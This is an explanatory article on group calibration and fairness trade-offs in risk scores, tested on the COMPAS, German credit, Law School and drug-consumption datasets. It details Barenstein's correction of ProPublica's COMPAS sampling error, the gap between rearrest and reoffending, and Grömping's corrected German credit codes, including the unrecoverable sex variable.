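# Calibration and fairness trade-offs on the COMPAS, German credit, Law School and drug-consumption datasets

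## What group calibration means and why these datasets are used to test it

A risk score estimates how likely a person is to have some outcome, such as missing loan payments or being arrested again. Courts, lenders and hospitals consult these scores when making decisions about people. Researchers in algorithmic fairness, a branch of machine learning, study whether the scores work equally well for groups defined by a protected attribute, such as race, sex or age. Much of this research concerns calibration and what a model has to give up to achieve it. Four small public datasets recur in the experiments: COMPAS, on criminal defendants in Florida; German credit, on bank borrowers in the 1970s; Law School, on American law students; and a survey of drug consumption.

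### Calibration, overall and by group

A score is calibrated if, of all the people who receive a score of p, a fraction p have the outcome. Group calibration requires this within every group. Suppose a model gives a score of 0.6 to 100 people in group A and 100 people in group B. If 60 people in each group have the outcome, the score is calibrated for both groups at that value. If 75 people in group A and 45 in group B have the outcome, 120 of the 200 people still have it, so the score is calibrated overall at that value but too low for group A and too high for group B. Group calibration concerns only frequencies, and the chapter *Classification* in Barocas, Hardt and Narayanan's textbook *Fairness and Machine Learning* (2023) warns against reading a calibrated score as any one person's probability.

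A judge who knew the figures of 75 for group A and 45 for group B would have good reason to take a score of 0.6 more seriously for a defendant from group A. The main practical argument for group calibration, made by Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2016) in *Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores*, is that users have a clear incentive to treat groups differently if equal scores stand for unequal risks. Pleiss, Raghavan and colleagues (2017) agree in *On Fairness and Calibration*, but note that a biased judge can still treat equal scores unequally even when they are calibrated. Educational testers were already using group calibration in the 1960s, according to Liu, Simchowitz and Hardt (2018) in *The implicit fairness criterion of unconstrained learning*.

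Some scores are not probabilities. COMPAS, a commercial tool for rating defendants, gives scores from 1 to 10, so the natural test is whether people with the same score have the outcome equally often in each group. *Fairness in machine learning* (2020) gives the example of a COMPAS score of 8, which corresponds to the same chance of rearrest for Black and white defendants. Liu and colleagues call this weaker property sufficiency, while other authors call it calibration. The difference matters little, because replacing each score with the frequency of the outcome among people with that score turns the weaker property into the stronger one.

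### From scores to decisions

Most decisions are yes or no, so someone must choose a cutoff. For example, suppose the members of two groups all score either 0.6 or 0.2, and both scores are calibrated in each group. Group A has 100 people at each score. Group B has 100 people at 0.6 and 300 at 0.2. The base rate, the share of a group that has the outcome, is 40 percent in group A (80 of 200) and 30 percent in group B (120 of 400). A cutoff of 0.5 selects everyone who scored 0.6.

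| Group A | Selected | Not selected |
|---|---|---|
| Has the outcome | 60 | 20 |
| Does not have it | 40 | 80 |

| Group B | Selected | Not selected |
|---|---|---|
| Has the outcome | 60 | 60 |
| Does not have it | 40 | 240 |

The false positive rate is the share of people without the outcome whom the rule selects, which is 40 of 120 (33 percent) in group A and 40 of 280 (14 percent) in group B. The false negative rate is the share of people with the outcome whom the rule misses, which is 25 percent in group A and 50 percent in group B. Both rates differ between the groups, so the rule does not satisfy equalized odds, which requires them to match. Hardt, Price and Srebro (2016) introduced this criterion in *Equality of Opportunity in Supervised Learning*.

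The same tables look perfectly fair when read down the columns. In both groups, 60 percent of those selected have the outcome, as do 20 percent of those not selected. This is predictive parity in the two-part sense that Benger and Ligett (2026) use in *Fair Decisions from Calibrated Scores*, though some earlier authors apply the term to the selected people alone. Predictive parity here depends on there being only two scores. With more scores, a single cutoff generally breaks it even when the scores are perfectly calibrated in each group.

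In 2016 the news organization ProPublica reported that, among defendants scored by COMPAS who did not reoffend, Black defendants were nearly twice as likely as white defendants to have a high-risk rating. Northpointe, which made COMPAS, replied that its scores had predictive parity. Chouldechova (2017), in *Fair prediction with disparate impact*, confirmed both findings on ProPublica's data and traced the unequal error rates to the groups' different base rates of reoffending, 51 percent for Black defendants and 39 percent for white defendants.

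Accuracy and the Brier score also measure how well a model predicts. Accuracy is the share of decisions that turn out right, which is 70 percent in group A and 75 percent in group B. The Brier score is the mean squared difference between the score and the outcome coded 0 or 1, so lower is better. A person who scored 0.6 adds 0.16 to the total if the outcome occurs and 0.36 if it does not. The Brier score is 0.20 in group A and 0.18 in group B. It suits work on calibration because it depends on how far the score was from the outcome, while accuracy depends only on which side of the cutoff the score falls. *Blackbox Post-Processing for Multiclass Fairness* (2022) uses the Brier score as the performance measure in experiments that include bar passage and cannabis use. Many papers also report the expected calibration error (ECE), the average gap between predicted and observed frequency over bins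 of the score.

### Three different trade-offs

There are at least three trade-offs involving calibration, fairness and accuracy, and some are easier to avoid than others. Papers often write about the trade-off between calibration and fairness, or between fairness and accuracy, as if there were only one.

**Calibration against accuracy.** In principle these do not conflict. The best possible score, the true frequency of the outcome among people with the same features and group, has the lowest Brier score and is also calibrated in every group. Liu and colleagues proved an approximate version. If a model's expected Brier score is L and the best possible one is L\*, then the average gap between its scores and the observed frequencies, taken group by group, is at most

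4 √(L − L\*).

An excess of 0.0001 therefore limits the gap to 0.04. For a single group that makes up a share q of the population, the limit is 2 √((L − L\*)/q), so the guarantee weakens as the group shrinks. The result helps explain why ordinary training often produces roughly calibrated scores, as Liu and colleagues observed on the Florida defendants. However, group-calibrated scores can still have a high loss. Giving everyone in group A a score of 0.4 and everyone in group B a score of 0.3 is perfectly group-calibrated, but it doesn't distinguish between individuals within a group, and the Brier scores rise to 0.24 and 0.21.

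Any loss of accuracy therefore comes from limited data and imperfect methods. In *Towards Fair and Calibrated Models*, Brahmbhatt, Rathore and colleagues (2023) tested models on all four datasets. When they picked the best-calibrated model for each, the change in accuracy ranged from −1.93 percent on COMPAS to +0.08 percent on German credit.

When base rates differ between groups, a group-calibrated score cannot also have equal error rates across groups unless it predicts perfectly. This theorem, due to Kleinberg and colleagues, measures error on the scores themselves, by comparing groups' average scores among people with the outcome and, separately, among people without it. The constraint is slightly looser for decisions made by applying a cutoff to the scores. *A Possibility in Algorithmic Fairness* (Reich and Vijaykumar, 2020) derives the conditions under which calibrated scores can give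 equal false positive and false negative rates at one shared cutoff, and constructs such scores for COMPAS.

**Calibration against other fairness measures.** Whether a group-calibrated score satisfies another fairness measure depends on the measure. Demographic parity requires that a decision select the same share of each group, or that average scores be equal. A group-calibrated score averages to each group's base rate, so average scores can match only if base rates do, and even a perfect predictor violates demographic parity when they differ. Proportional equality (PE) is the difference between the ratio of two groups' predicted rates and the ratio of their actual rates, so zero is best. In the example, the average scores are 0.4 and 0.3, the same as the base rates, so PE is zero. Brahmbhatt and colleagues proved that PE is zero for every group-calibrated score.

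They present the proof as a case where the earlier impossibility result does not apply. That is correct, but only because they changed the fairness measure; the conflict with equalized odds remains. The guarantee also covers scores, not decisions. With a cutoff of 0.5, the rule selects 50 percent of group A and 25 percent of group B, a ratio of 2, while the ratio of their base rates is 1.33. A low PE also does not imply good calibration, since a model can get each group's average right and most individual scores wrong. Although the two properties are compatible in theory, improving one can worsen the other in an experiment. When Brahmbhatt and colleagues tuned their COMPAS models for PE alone, PE improved by 92.53 percent, but ECE worsened by 23.61 percent and accuracy fell by 2.67 percent.

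### Post-processing and training-time methods

A calibration constraint is any requirement or penalty that pushes a model towards group calibration. Researchers can apply one during or after training.

Post-processing changes a trained model's scores or decisions without retraining it. Brahmbhatt and colleagues adapted temperature scaling, which divides a neural network's raw outputs by a number T before converting them into probabilities. With two possible outcomes, a T above 1 draws scores towards 0.5 and a T below 1 spreads them towards 0 and 1. They fitted a separate T for each group on held-out data. No score crosses 0.5, so decisions at that cutoff and their accuracy stay the same. Hardt and colleagues instead used post-processing to reach equalized odds, by setting cutoffs group by group, with some randomization where necessary. Their procedure uses only a person's score and group.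 This makes post-processing convenient when nobody can retrain the model, though both methods require knowing each new person's group.

Training-time methods change the loss or the constraints while the model is learning. Brahmbhatt and colleagues mostly added a penalty for poor calibration to the usual prediction loss:

total loss = prediction loss + λ × [(1 − ρ) × penalty in group 0 + ρ × penalty in group 1].

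A larger λ puts more weight on calibration relative to prediction. ρ divides the weight between the groups, and setting it to one half keeps a large group from dominating a small one. Pleiss and colleagues point out that recalibrating a model after training it for equal error rates would undo the equality, because recalibration changes the scores.

### The four datasets

The COMPAS task is to predict whether a defendant in Broward County, Florida, will be booked into jail for a new offense within two years. German credit asks whether a borrower at a bank in southern Germany will make every payment on time. Law School asks whether a student will pass the bar exam. The drug-consumption task is to predict a person's use of a drug, often cannabis, from demographic details and personality measurements. Brahmbhatt and colleagues worked with these versions:

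| Dataset | People | Groups by | Smaller group's share | Base rate, smaller group | Base rate, larger group |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| COMPAS | 5,278 | Race | 40% | 61% | 49% |
| German credit | 1,000 | Sex | 15% | 60% | 72% |
| Law School | 1,823 | Sex | 46% | 51% | 55% |
| Drug consumption | 1,885 | Race | 9% | 83% | 79% |

The base rates in the COMPAS row are the complements of Chouldechova's 39 and 51 percent, which suggests that Brahmbhatt and colleagues counted staying out of jail as the outcome. A base rate is hard to interpret without knowing which result the researcher coded as 1.

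In *Algorithmic Fairness Datasets*, Fabris, Messina and colleagues (2022) reviewed 558 fairness papers from 2014 to June 2021 and found COMPAS in 81, German credit in 35, Law School in 17 and drug consumption in fewer than ten. They attribute the popularity of the leading datasets to a few influential early papers, which gave other researchers a clear incentive to use the same data. Le Quy, Roy and colleagues (2021) stress in *A survey on datasets for fairness-aware machine learning* that a new method needs an empirical test, and a shared dataset lets readers compare its results with earlier ones. The popular datasets also record real people, include protected attributes and have base rates that differ between groups, which is necessary for calibration to conflict with equal error rates.

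The datasets' small size also makes it practical to train many models. For one loss function on German credit, Brahmbhatt and colleagues list 132 combinations of λ and ρ and repeat their experiments with five random seeds. That makes 660 training runs, which is manageable on a single graphics processor only because the table has 1,000 rows.

Researchers still use these datasets. *Targeted Learning for Inference on Data Fairness* (2025) analyzes Law School and calls it common in the field, *Set to Be Fair* (2025) uses the drug-consumption data, and Benger and Ligett test their 2026 method on COMPAS. But results on small datasets can be noisy. *FFB* (2023), a benchmark of training-time methods, measured a gap in equalized odds between the sexes of 14.45 ± 11.55 on German credit and marked the dataset as not recommended. Fabris and colleagues add that German credit does not reliably record sex.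 They think using a popular dataset mainly shows that researchers know the field's conventions and did not invent data to suit their algorithm, and they advise skepticism towards any larger claim about the real world.

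## Preparing the COMPAS data: the sampling error and the rearrest label

Reporters at ProPublica, not Northpointe, compiled the COMPAS dataset in 2016 to audit the tool from outside. *How We Analyzed the COMPAS Recidivism Algorithm* describes their procedure. They obtained the scores of 18,610 people from 2013 and 2014 through a public records request to the Broward County Sheriff's Office. The county used COMPAS mainly to decide whether to hold or release defendants before trial, so the reporters kept only the 11,757 people scored at that stage. They downloaded criminal records through April 1, 2016 from the county clerk's website and matched them to the scores by name and date of birth. In a random sample of 400 cases, they found an error rate of 3.75 percent.

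The outcome in the file is a new arrest. ProPublica counted defendants as recidivists if they went to jail for an offense committed after the one that led to the score and within two years of the scoring. It left out traffic tickets, some municipal ordinance violations and arrests for missing a court date. The two-year window came from Northpointe's guide for practitioners.

### The 2016 dispute

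COMPAS labels scores of 1 to 4 low, 5 to 7 medium and 8 to 10 high. ProPublica merged medium and high into a single higher-risk group and compared the ratings with what happened over the next two years:

| | Low rating | Higher-risk rating |
|---|---|---|
| Black defendants, no new arrest | 990 | 805 |
| Black defendants, new arrest | 532 | 1,369 |
| White defendants, no new arrest | 1,139 | 349 |
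| White defendants, new arrest | 461 | 505 |

The reporters calculated error rates within each row of this table. Of the 1,795 Black defendants without a new arrest, 805 had a higher-risk rating, a false positive rate of 45 percent. The rate for white defendants was 23 percent. Among people with a new arrest, 28 percent of Black defendants and 48 percent of white defendants had a low rating.

Northpointe read the table by column, comparing defendants who had the same rating. Among those rated higher-risk, 63 percent of Black defendants and 59 percent of white defendants had a new arrest. Among those rated low-risk, the rates were 35 and 29 percent. The company called this predictive parity, and added that COMPAS ranks people about equally well in both groups. A common measure of ranking is the AUC, the chance that a random person with a new arrest has a higher score than a random person without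 one. *Fairness Evaluation in Presence of Biased Noisy Labels* (Fogliato, G'Sell and Chouldechova, 2020) reports an AUC of about 0.69 for each race. Three other critics of the article, Flores, Bechtel and Lowenkamp, tested calibration itself and found that adding race to the score did not improve the prediction of rearrest by a statistically significant amount.

A six-point gap among people with a low rating is rather large to call parity, but some of it comes from the width of the categories. Responsibly's *Demo*, a worked example from a Python toolkit for auditing models, tabulates every score by race in a slightly smaller version of the file. Within the low category, Black defendants have an average score of 2.5 and white defendants 2.1, so the two groups would differ even if each score meant the same for both.

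Neither side had its sums wrong. Both findings can hold at once because the two groups' base rates differ, as Chouldechova showed.

### From 11,757 defendants to 5,278

A paper that reports results on COMPAS may have used any of several files. Barenstein (2019) traced their origins in *ProPublica's COMPAS Data Revisited*. ProPublica dropped the last 756 people by identification number, for reasons Barenstein could not establish. It then dropped another 670 for whom it had found no usable case record, which left 10,331. To study outcomes over two years, it tried to remove everyone it had not followed for that long, which left 7,214. ProPublica's table of errors by race uses this last version.

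For its regressions, ProPublica also needed to know what each person was accused of, so it kept only people with a charge or arrest within 30 days of the scoring. It also dropped ordinary traffic offenses, which left 6,172 people. Papers on racial fairness often also remove everyone who is neither Black nor white.

| Version | People | Base rate | Black defendants | White defendants |
|---|---|---|---|---|
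| Two-year table | 7,214 | 45.1% | 51.4% | 39.4% |
| With a matching charge | 6,172 | 45.5% | 52.3% | 39.1% |
| Black and white defendants only | 5,278 | 47.0% | 52.3% | 39.1% |

The last step discards 894 people, 509 of them Hispanic, which is a substantive choice as well as a convenience. *The Biased Algorithm* (2019), a law review article, reports an empirical study of pretrial risk scores that focused on Hispanic defendants because earlier researchers had shown so little interest in them.

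Papers also differ on which outcome they code as 1. In the original file, 1 means a new arrest, but Brahmbhatt and colleagues seem to have reversed this coding.

Reversing the label's coding does not change accuracy or the Brier score. But it swaps the false positive and false negative rates, so a method that equalizes only one of them will equalize the other error rate instead. It also changes proportional equality, which compares ratios. The base rate for Black defendants is 1.34 times that for white defendants if rearrest is coded as 1, and 0.78 times if no rearrest is coded as 1.

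The vocabulary can mislead too. In Responsibly, the "acceptance rate" is the share of defendants given a higher-risk rating, so its figures of 58 percent for Black defendants and 33 percent for white defendants can be misread as leniency towards Black defendants. In *It's COMPASlicated* (2021), Bao, Zhou and colleagues mention that one of them had several times reviewed papers that treated a high-risk prediction as the preferred outcome for the defendant because it was the "positive" label in the dataset.

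### People who could enter the file only by reoffending

ProPublica made a mistake when it reduced the data from 10,331 people to 7,214. Its criminal records stop on April 1, 2016, so nobody scored after April 1, 2014 could have two full years of follow-up. A table of two-year outcomes should leave them out. The reporters instead kept anyone who had either at least two years of observation outside jail and prison or a new arrest within two years.

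Suppose 100 people received scores in June 2014, and 35 of them had a new arrest before the records stopped. The other 65 drop out because they meet neither condition for inclusion, so only the 35 recidivists from that month remain in the table.

Barenstein found the error by plotting defendants according to their scoring dates. Of the people in the table scored in each quarter through March 2014, between 35 and 38 percent had a new arrest within two years. That share rises to 99 percent for the second quarter of 2014 and 100 percent after that. The two-year table includes all but two of the 3,473 people in the 10,331-person file who had a new arrest at any time, but only 3,743 of the 6,858 who had none.

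His correction removes the 998 people with scoring dates after April 1, 2014, all of them recidivists:

published table: 3,251 / 7,214 = 45.1%

corrected table: 2,253 / 6,216 = 36.2%

The published table thus has 44 percent more two-year recidivists than it should have.

The corrected figure is also approximate. Someone who spends months in jail needs longer to accumulate two years at liberty, and the original rule accounted for this only among people without a new arrest. Barenstein therefore thinks a cutoff in early January 2014 would be cleaner, though it makes little difference, since a January 15 cutoff gives 36.3 percent. He also ran a survival analysis, which uses each person's data for as long as the records cover them, on all 10,331 people. This gave a two-year rate of 34.2 percent, so the rate in the corrected table may still be slightly too high. He attributes the difference to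 the later defendants, whom the corrected table leaves out.

The mistake does not affect all fairness measures equally. These percentages come from his counts by race:

| | Black, published | Black, corrected | White, published | White, corrected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base rate | 51.4 | 42.8 | 39.4 | 30.2 |
| False positive rate | 44.8 | 44.8 | 23.5 | 23.5 |
| False negative rate | 28.0 | 27.9 | 47.7 | 48.8 |
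| New arrest, given a higher-risk rating | 63.0 | 54.6 | 59.1 | 48.6 |
| New arrest, given a low rating | 35.0 | 27.5 | 28.8 | 21.6 |

The correction leaves the false positive rate unchanged, because that rate involves only people without a new arrest and the correction removes none of them. The false negative rate changes little, because 62 percent of the 998 extra recidivists had a higher-risk rating, close to the 63 percent among the other recidivists. The racial gap in error rates that made the 2016 article famous therefore remains after the correction.

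The last two rows of the table change a great deal, and they are the ones that matter for calibration, because they give the frequency of the outcome among people with a given rating. A short calculation shows how far the error reaches. If the extra recidivists have the same spread of scores as the others, they multiply the number of recidivists at every score by 3,251 / 2,253, or 1.44, and leave the number of non-recidivists unchanged. Hence, at every score,

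corrected odds = published odds / 1.44.

A model that is perfectly calibrated on the published table will give a score of 0.50 to people whose corrected recidivism rate is 0.41, and a score of 0.20 to people whose corrected rate is 0.15. The usual experiment would not reveal this error, because a random split puts the surplus recidivists into both the training and test sets, so the model's expected calibration error on held-out data from the same table can still be zero.

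The surplus also differs by race, inflating the number of recidivists by a factor of 1.41 among Black defendants and 1.50 among white defendants. Correcting it widens the racial gap in rearrest rates among people with a higher-risk rating from 3.8 to 6.0 percentage points. By the ordinary formula for comparing two proportions, that gap is 1.9 standard errors on the published counts and 2.7 on the corrected ones. Northpointe's claim of parity therefore looks weaker on the corrected data, although the width of the categories also matters. Barenstein points out that Northpointe used the same published file in its reply and did not notice the mistake. The correction also changes the target for proportional equality, because the ratio of the two base rates rises from 1.31 to 1.42.

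Including the scoring date among a model's inputs makes the problem worse, because the model can learn to predict a new arrest for anyone scored after April 1, 2014. Fabris and colleagues list the time-dependent recidivism rate as a form of data leakage, meaning that an input reveals the label.

The 6,172-person and 5,278-person files contain the same error, because the later filters use charges and race but not the scoring date. A row count may not show which file a paper used, because the corrected two-year table happens to have 5,271 Black and white defendants, only seven fewer than the uncorrected file that many papers use. The official release is unlikely to change. Criminal Justice Datasheets' *Correctional Offender Management Profiling for Alternative Sanctions (COMPAS)*, a descriptive sheet for users of the file, lists it as no longer maintained. Each analyst therefore has to make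 the correction, which takes one line of code.

### Rearrest is not reoffending

Even in a correctly drawn sample, the outcome is still arrest. Bao and colleagues argue that nobody observes crime directly, and that arrest records also reflect where police patrol and whom they stop. If police catch a different share of offenders in each group, a score that is calibrated for arrest can be badly calibrated for offending.

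If 100 Black and 100 white defendants have the same score and 60 in each group are arrested again, the score looks calibrated across groups. But if police arrest four in five of the Black defendants who reoffend and two in three of the white defendants who do, then 75 Black defendants and 90 white defendants reoffended. The score therefore understates the risk of reoffending more for white defendants than for Black defendants.

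Racial differences in policing depend on the offense. For drug crimes, Fogliato and colleagues cite surveys in which white people are at least as likely as Black people to use or sell drugs, while Black people are more than twice as likely to be arrested for it. For violent crimes, the limited evidence they cite suggests that unequal enforcement is not a major factor in arrests. Bao and colleagues are more doubtful, citing later work led by Fogliato in which the chance of arrest for a violent crime also varied with race. Lower-level offenses make up most arrests in existing data, and the usual COMPAS task counts them alongside violent ones.

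The same difficulty affects the inputs, which are mostly criminal history. Bao and colleagues quote the legal scholar Sandra Mayson, a former public defender in New Orleans. She could infer little from a Black man's three past arrests except that he lived in the city, but she took three arrests as a bad sign in a white man. The race labels are also doubtful. In one study of criminal justice records, officers' racial designations were inconsistent for everyone except people recorded as Black. The COMPAS file also treats Hispanic as a race instead of an ethnicity.

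Some outcomes are missing for reasons unrelated to policing. Criminal Justice Datasheets notes that the file contains only Broward County charges, so a defendant who reoffends in Miami is recorded as not reoffending. The two-year follow-up starts at the scoring even for people in custody, who have less opportunity to reoffend. Analysts cannot easily adjust for this because, according to Fabris and colleagues, the file does not clearly indicate who was jailed before trial.

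### How many missed offenders it would take

Since nobody can correct the label, Fogliato and colleagues asked how wrong it would have to be to change the conclusions. They call people who reoffended without an arrest hidden recidivists, and use α for the proportion of all white defendants who are hidden recidivists. In their main analysis, they assume that nobody was falsely arrested and that the records for Black defendants are complete. They admit that both assumptions are implausible and make them to simplify the exposition. One can also read α as the amount by which the share of hidden recidivists among white defendants exceeds the share among Black defendants.

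Their first test of calibration is a logistic regression that predicts the outcome from the score and race, and the score passes if race has no significant effect. COMPAS passes on the recorded arrests. With α at 0.04, it would fail under some distributions of the hidden recidivists over the scores. With α at about 0.07, it might fail however they were distributed. If the sample is the 2,454 white defendants in the two-year table, these values of α correspond to roughly 98 and 172 people.

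Missed offenders can either break or create parity between Black and white defendants, depending on their risk ratings. For example, if 98 missed offenders were all white defendants rated higher-risk, the share of that group who reoffended would rise from 59 to 71 percent, well above the 63 percent for Black defendants with the same rating. If all 98 were white defendants rated low-risk, the share in that group would rise from 29 to 35 percent, matching the figure for Black defendants.

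The second test uses a chi-squared statistic to compare the races at each of the ten scores. COMPAS passes on recorded arrests, with a p-value of 0.49. Fogliato and colleagues found that it would fail with as few as 20 hidden recidivists, all with a score of 8. When they limited how many could share a single score, the number rose to 30, spread over scores 6, 7 and 8.

Twenty people is a small number, but it assumes the worst case. In the tabulation by Responsibly, only 96 white defendants have a score of 8, so about a fifth of them would have to be hidden recidivists while no other score had any. The data give no reason to expect this, but they don't rule it out. The 0.07 figure is more troubling because it depends much less on how the missed offenders are distributed across scores. A difference of seven percentage points in undetected reoffending doesn't seem far-fetched for a label that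 includes drug offenses.

Fogliato and colleagues set α at 0.12, enough to raise the white recidivism rate to the Black one. For most distributions of the hidden recidivists, the racial gaps in error rates then became larger than in the recorded data. If many white offenders with low scores escape arrest, COMPAS misses even more white reoffenders than the records show. Many readers had thought the gaps came from unequal recidivism and would disappear if the two races reoffended equally often.

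Label noise can also make a score look worse than it is. The same researchers built a risk score from Pennsylvania sentencing records that clearly overestimated the rearrest risk of white offenders. But hidden recidivism of 3 percent among them could be enough to make the score calibrated for reoffending.

Fogliato and colleagues start from the COMPAS error rates in the published two-year table, which includes the surplus recidivists. The thresholds of 0.04, 0.07 and 20 might therefore all be different on the corrected data.

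### Whether to use the file, and what to state

Bao and colleagues advise researchers to stop using COMPAS as a generic example for new fairness methods. They argue that comparing algorithms on this dataset can mislead, and that readers may mistake the best-performing algorithm for a proposal about criminal justice. They would prefer a well-designed simulation, in which the true outcome is known, even when a reviewer insists on real data for its own sake.

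Researchers who keep using COMPAS mostly justify it by the need for comparison with earlier work. *Beyond Incompatibility* (2022) accepts the criticisms but reports COMPAS results because it improves on a method that earlier authors had tried on the same data. It presents the results only as a technical comparison and warns that no reliable ground truth exists. *Partial Identification Approach to Counterfactual Fairness Assessment* (2025) still uses the file as its real-world case study. Fabris and colleagues also credit the file with being fairly recent and capturing relevant aspects of a tool that a court system used, whereas the income-prediction task in Adult, the most popular fairness dataset, is contrived.

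The comparison argument is sound within limits. Researchers can use the file to test how a calibration method behaves on a few thousand real records with unequal base rates, provided they state that the target is rearrest, but these tests cannot establish that the method would make decisions about defendants fairer. Running the old, uncorrected version for comparison is also defensible if the corrected results appear next to it.

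Because no standard preparation exists beyond ProPublica's own, two papers with the same dataset name may not be comparable at all. A usable report on COMPAS gives the following:

- The starting file and the final number of people in each group, including which racial groups the analyst dropped.
- Whether people with scoring dates after April 1, 2014 are still in it. If they are, every calibration figure refers to an inflated base rate.
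- The outcome column. One column marks a new arrest at any time and another marks a new arrest within two years, and in the two-year table they disagree for 220 people.
- Which result counts as 1, and whether a "positive" prediction is good or bad for the defendant.
- The inputs, and in particular whether they include the scoring date or the COMPAS score itself. Age needs care as well: Barenstein found that the file gives people's ages as of April 2016, when the reporters collected the data, so some defendants were younger at their scoring than the file implies.
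- The cutoff, if the analyst turns COMPAS scores into decisions. With only scores of 8 to 10 counted as high risk, ProPublica found that Black defendants were three times as likely as white defendants to receive a false high-risk rating, instead of about twice as likely.
- The word "rearrest" for the outcome, wherever the results appear.

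## Preparing the German credit data: wrong codes and a missing sex variable

The main fault in the German credit file is its documentation, whereas the main fault in the COMPAS file is in which people ProPublica kept. For 25 years, the German credit documentation gave the wrong meanings for many of the codes, including the one researchers used to tell women from men.

### Where the loans came from

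Fabris and colleagues trace the data to a regional bank in southern Germany, most likely Hypo Bank. Walter Häußler used the data in the late 1970s in a doctoral thesis on automated credit decisions. Hans Hofmann of the University of Hamburg presumably gave them to Statlog, a European research project. The data reached the UCI Machine Learning Repository, a public archive, in November 1994. Fairness Measures' *Datasets and Software for Detecting Algorithmic Discrimination* instead names the credit rating agency SCHUFA as the source. A bank is more plausible because one attribute counts the loans a borrower has had "at this bank".

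Each of the 1,000 rows describes someone who took out a loan between 1973 and 1975. Twenty attributes cover the loan and the borrower's finances and personal situation. 700 loans are good, meaning the borrower paid every installment on time. The other 300 are bad, which can mean anything from a late payment to default.

### Why a score from this file is not a probability of default

A model trained on these labels predicts any kind of trouble with repayment, so "probability of default" is the wrong name for its score. The 30 percent base rate is artificial. The UCI Machine Learning Repository's page for the corrected file, *South German Credit* (2019), describes a stratified sample with "bad credits heavily oversampled". Fabris and colleagues explain that this made the two classes more balanced. The page does not give the bank's real share of bad loans.

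The effect resembles that of the surplus recidivists in COMPAS, except that nobody knows its size. Let π be the bank's real share of bad loans, and suppose that the sampling was random among the good loans and among the bad ones. Then, at every score,

real odds of a bad loan = odds in the file × [π / (1 − π)] / [0.30 / 0.70].

Two invented values of π show how much this could matter for a model that is perfectly calibrated on the file:

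| Score for a bad loan | Real risk if π is 10% | Real risk if π is 5% |
|---|---|---|
| 0.17 | 0.05 | 0.02 |
| 0.30 | 0.10 | 0.05 |
| 0.50 | 0.21 | 0.11 |
| 0.80 | 0.51 | 0.33 |

As with COMPAS, held-out rows cannot reveal the problem, which matters most to anyone who uses the scores to make decisions. The dataset's cost matrix, reproduced in the source code of Responsibly, sets the cost of accepting a bad borrower at five times the cost of refusing a good one. A lender with those costs should refuse anyone whose risk exceeds one in six. If π were 5 percent, a borrower would reach that risk at a score of about 0.62, and a lender who applied the one-in-six rule directly to the scores would refuse people with a real risk of 2.4 percent.

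Comparisons between groups are safer. If the sampling depended only on the outcome, the correction multiplies the odds by the same factor in every group. Two groups with equal credit risk at a given score in the file would therefore also have equal risk at that score at the bank. Under the same assumption, false positive and false negative rates do not change.

The ratio of base rates does change, which changes the target for proportional equality. In the groups that Brahmbhatt and colleagues used, 60 and 72 percent of loans are good, a ratio of 0.83. With π at 5 percent, the rates would be 92 and 95 percent and the ratio 0.97. Much of the gap that a model must reproduce to satisfy proportional equality may therefore come from the sampling.

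The file also leaves out everyone the bank turned down. A clerk had already judged all the people in it creditworthy, though several descriptions call them applicants. Fabris and colleagues note that this matters less if a lender uses the score only after a similar screening. Calibration on this file is weak evidence of calibration for applicants in general, especially if the clerks were stricter with one group than another.

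### What Grömping corrected

In 2019 the statistician Ulrike Grömping published a report on the errors and donated a corrected version of the data, called South German Credit, to the UCI Machine Learning Repository. The corrected version covers the same 1,000 borrowers. The table compares some of its codes with the old meanings, taken from UCI's original code list and from the help page *Statlog German Credit* in klaR, an R package that includes the old file. Amounts are in Deutsche Marks.

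| Attribute and code | Old meaning | Corrected meaning |
|---|---|---|
| Checking account, 2 | 0 to 200 marks | Below 0 marks |
| Checking account, 4 | No checking account | 200 marks or more |
| Credit history, 0 | No credits taken, or all repaid on time | Delay in past payments |
| Credit history, 4 | Critical account, or credits elsewhere | All credits at this bank repaid on time |
| Savings, 1 | Under 100 marks | Unknown, or no savings account |
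| Savings, 5 | Unknown, or no savings account | 1,000 marks or more |
| Purpose of loan, 9 | Business | Retraining |
| Installments as share of disposable income, 4 | 4 percent | Under 20 percent |
| Foreign worker, the more common value | Foreign worker | Not a foreign worker |

Some of these errors reverse the meaning of a code. The old list assigned code 4 for credit history to borrowers with the worst record, when it actually marks an excellent one. Under the old foreign-worker label, fewer than 5 percent of a German bank's borrowers would have been German.

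The old documentation also listed seven attributes as numeric, but only the loan's duration, its amount and the borrower's age are actual numbers. The other four are codes for ranges. The installment code runs in reverse, from 1 for at least 35 percent of disposable income to 4 for under 20 percent. Someone also changed the loan amounts with an unknown transformation that preserved only their order.

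The wrong labels don't affect the results of most calibration experiments, because renaming the codes changes neither a model's predictions nor its calibration error. They do mislead researchers who interpret the model. For example, under the old list, a model that assigns low risk to credit history 4 seems to rate applicants with critical accounts as low risk.

The wrong codes also cause errors when a researcher uses them to define groups. On the old file, a comparison of foreign workers with everyone else would have the correct numbers, but the labels of the two groups would be swapped. Swapping them back would correct the comparison, but a comparison by sex cannot be corrected this way.

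### Why nobody can recover the borrowers' sex

The file never had a column for sex. A single attribute combines it with marital status:

| Code | People | Old meaning | Corrected meaning |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50 | Divorced or separated man | Divorced or separated man |
| 2 | 310 | Divorced, separated or married woman | Woman who is not single, or single man |
| 3 | 548 | Single man | Married or widowed man |
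| 4 | 92 | Married or widowed man | Single woman |

The old list had a fifth code, for single women, which nobody in the file has. More than half of the bank's borrowers were single men according to the old labels, so the absence of single women might have been a warning that the labels were wrong.

Researchers who relied on that list counted code 2 as women and everyone else as men. *The Fairness of Credit Scoring Models* (2022) therefore reports 310 women and 690 men. Under the corrected codes, the 690 people counted as men include 92 single women, and the 310 counted as women include an unknown number of single men. The file could contain anywhere from 92 to 402 women. This range assumes that the codes cover every woman, but according to the UCI page, the list has no clear place for widows.

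A calibration result "by sex" on the old file therefore compares code 2 with codes 1, 3 and 4. *Fairness in Machine Learning with Tractable Models* (2019) found that women were 27 percent more likely than men to have bad credit. With 310 people in code 2, 690 in the other codes and 300 bad loans in all, the rates of bad credit are about 35 and 28 percent. The two groups do differ, but the single men in code 2 could account for the difference, so it is not reliable evidence about women. The gap in equalized odds "between the sexes" that the 2023 benchmark FFB measured on this dataset has the same flaw.

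Dropping code 2 does not solve the problem, because it discards almost a third of the data and leaves 92 single women and 598 men who are or have been married, so any difference between the sexes could be due to marital status. Another R package offers Fahrmeir's *Credit Score Data From a South German Bank*, which also has 700 good and 300 bad payers and includes a column for sex. Its documentation does not give the source of that column, so it cannot be used to determine each person's sex in the larger file.

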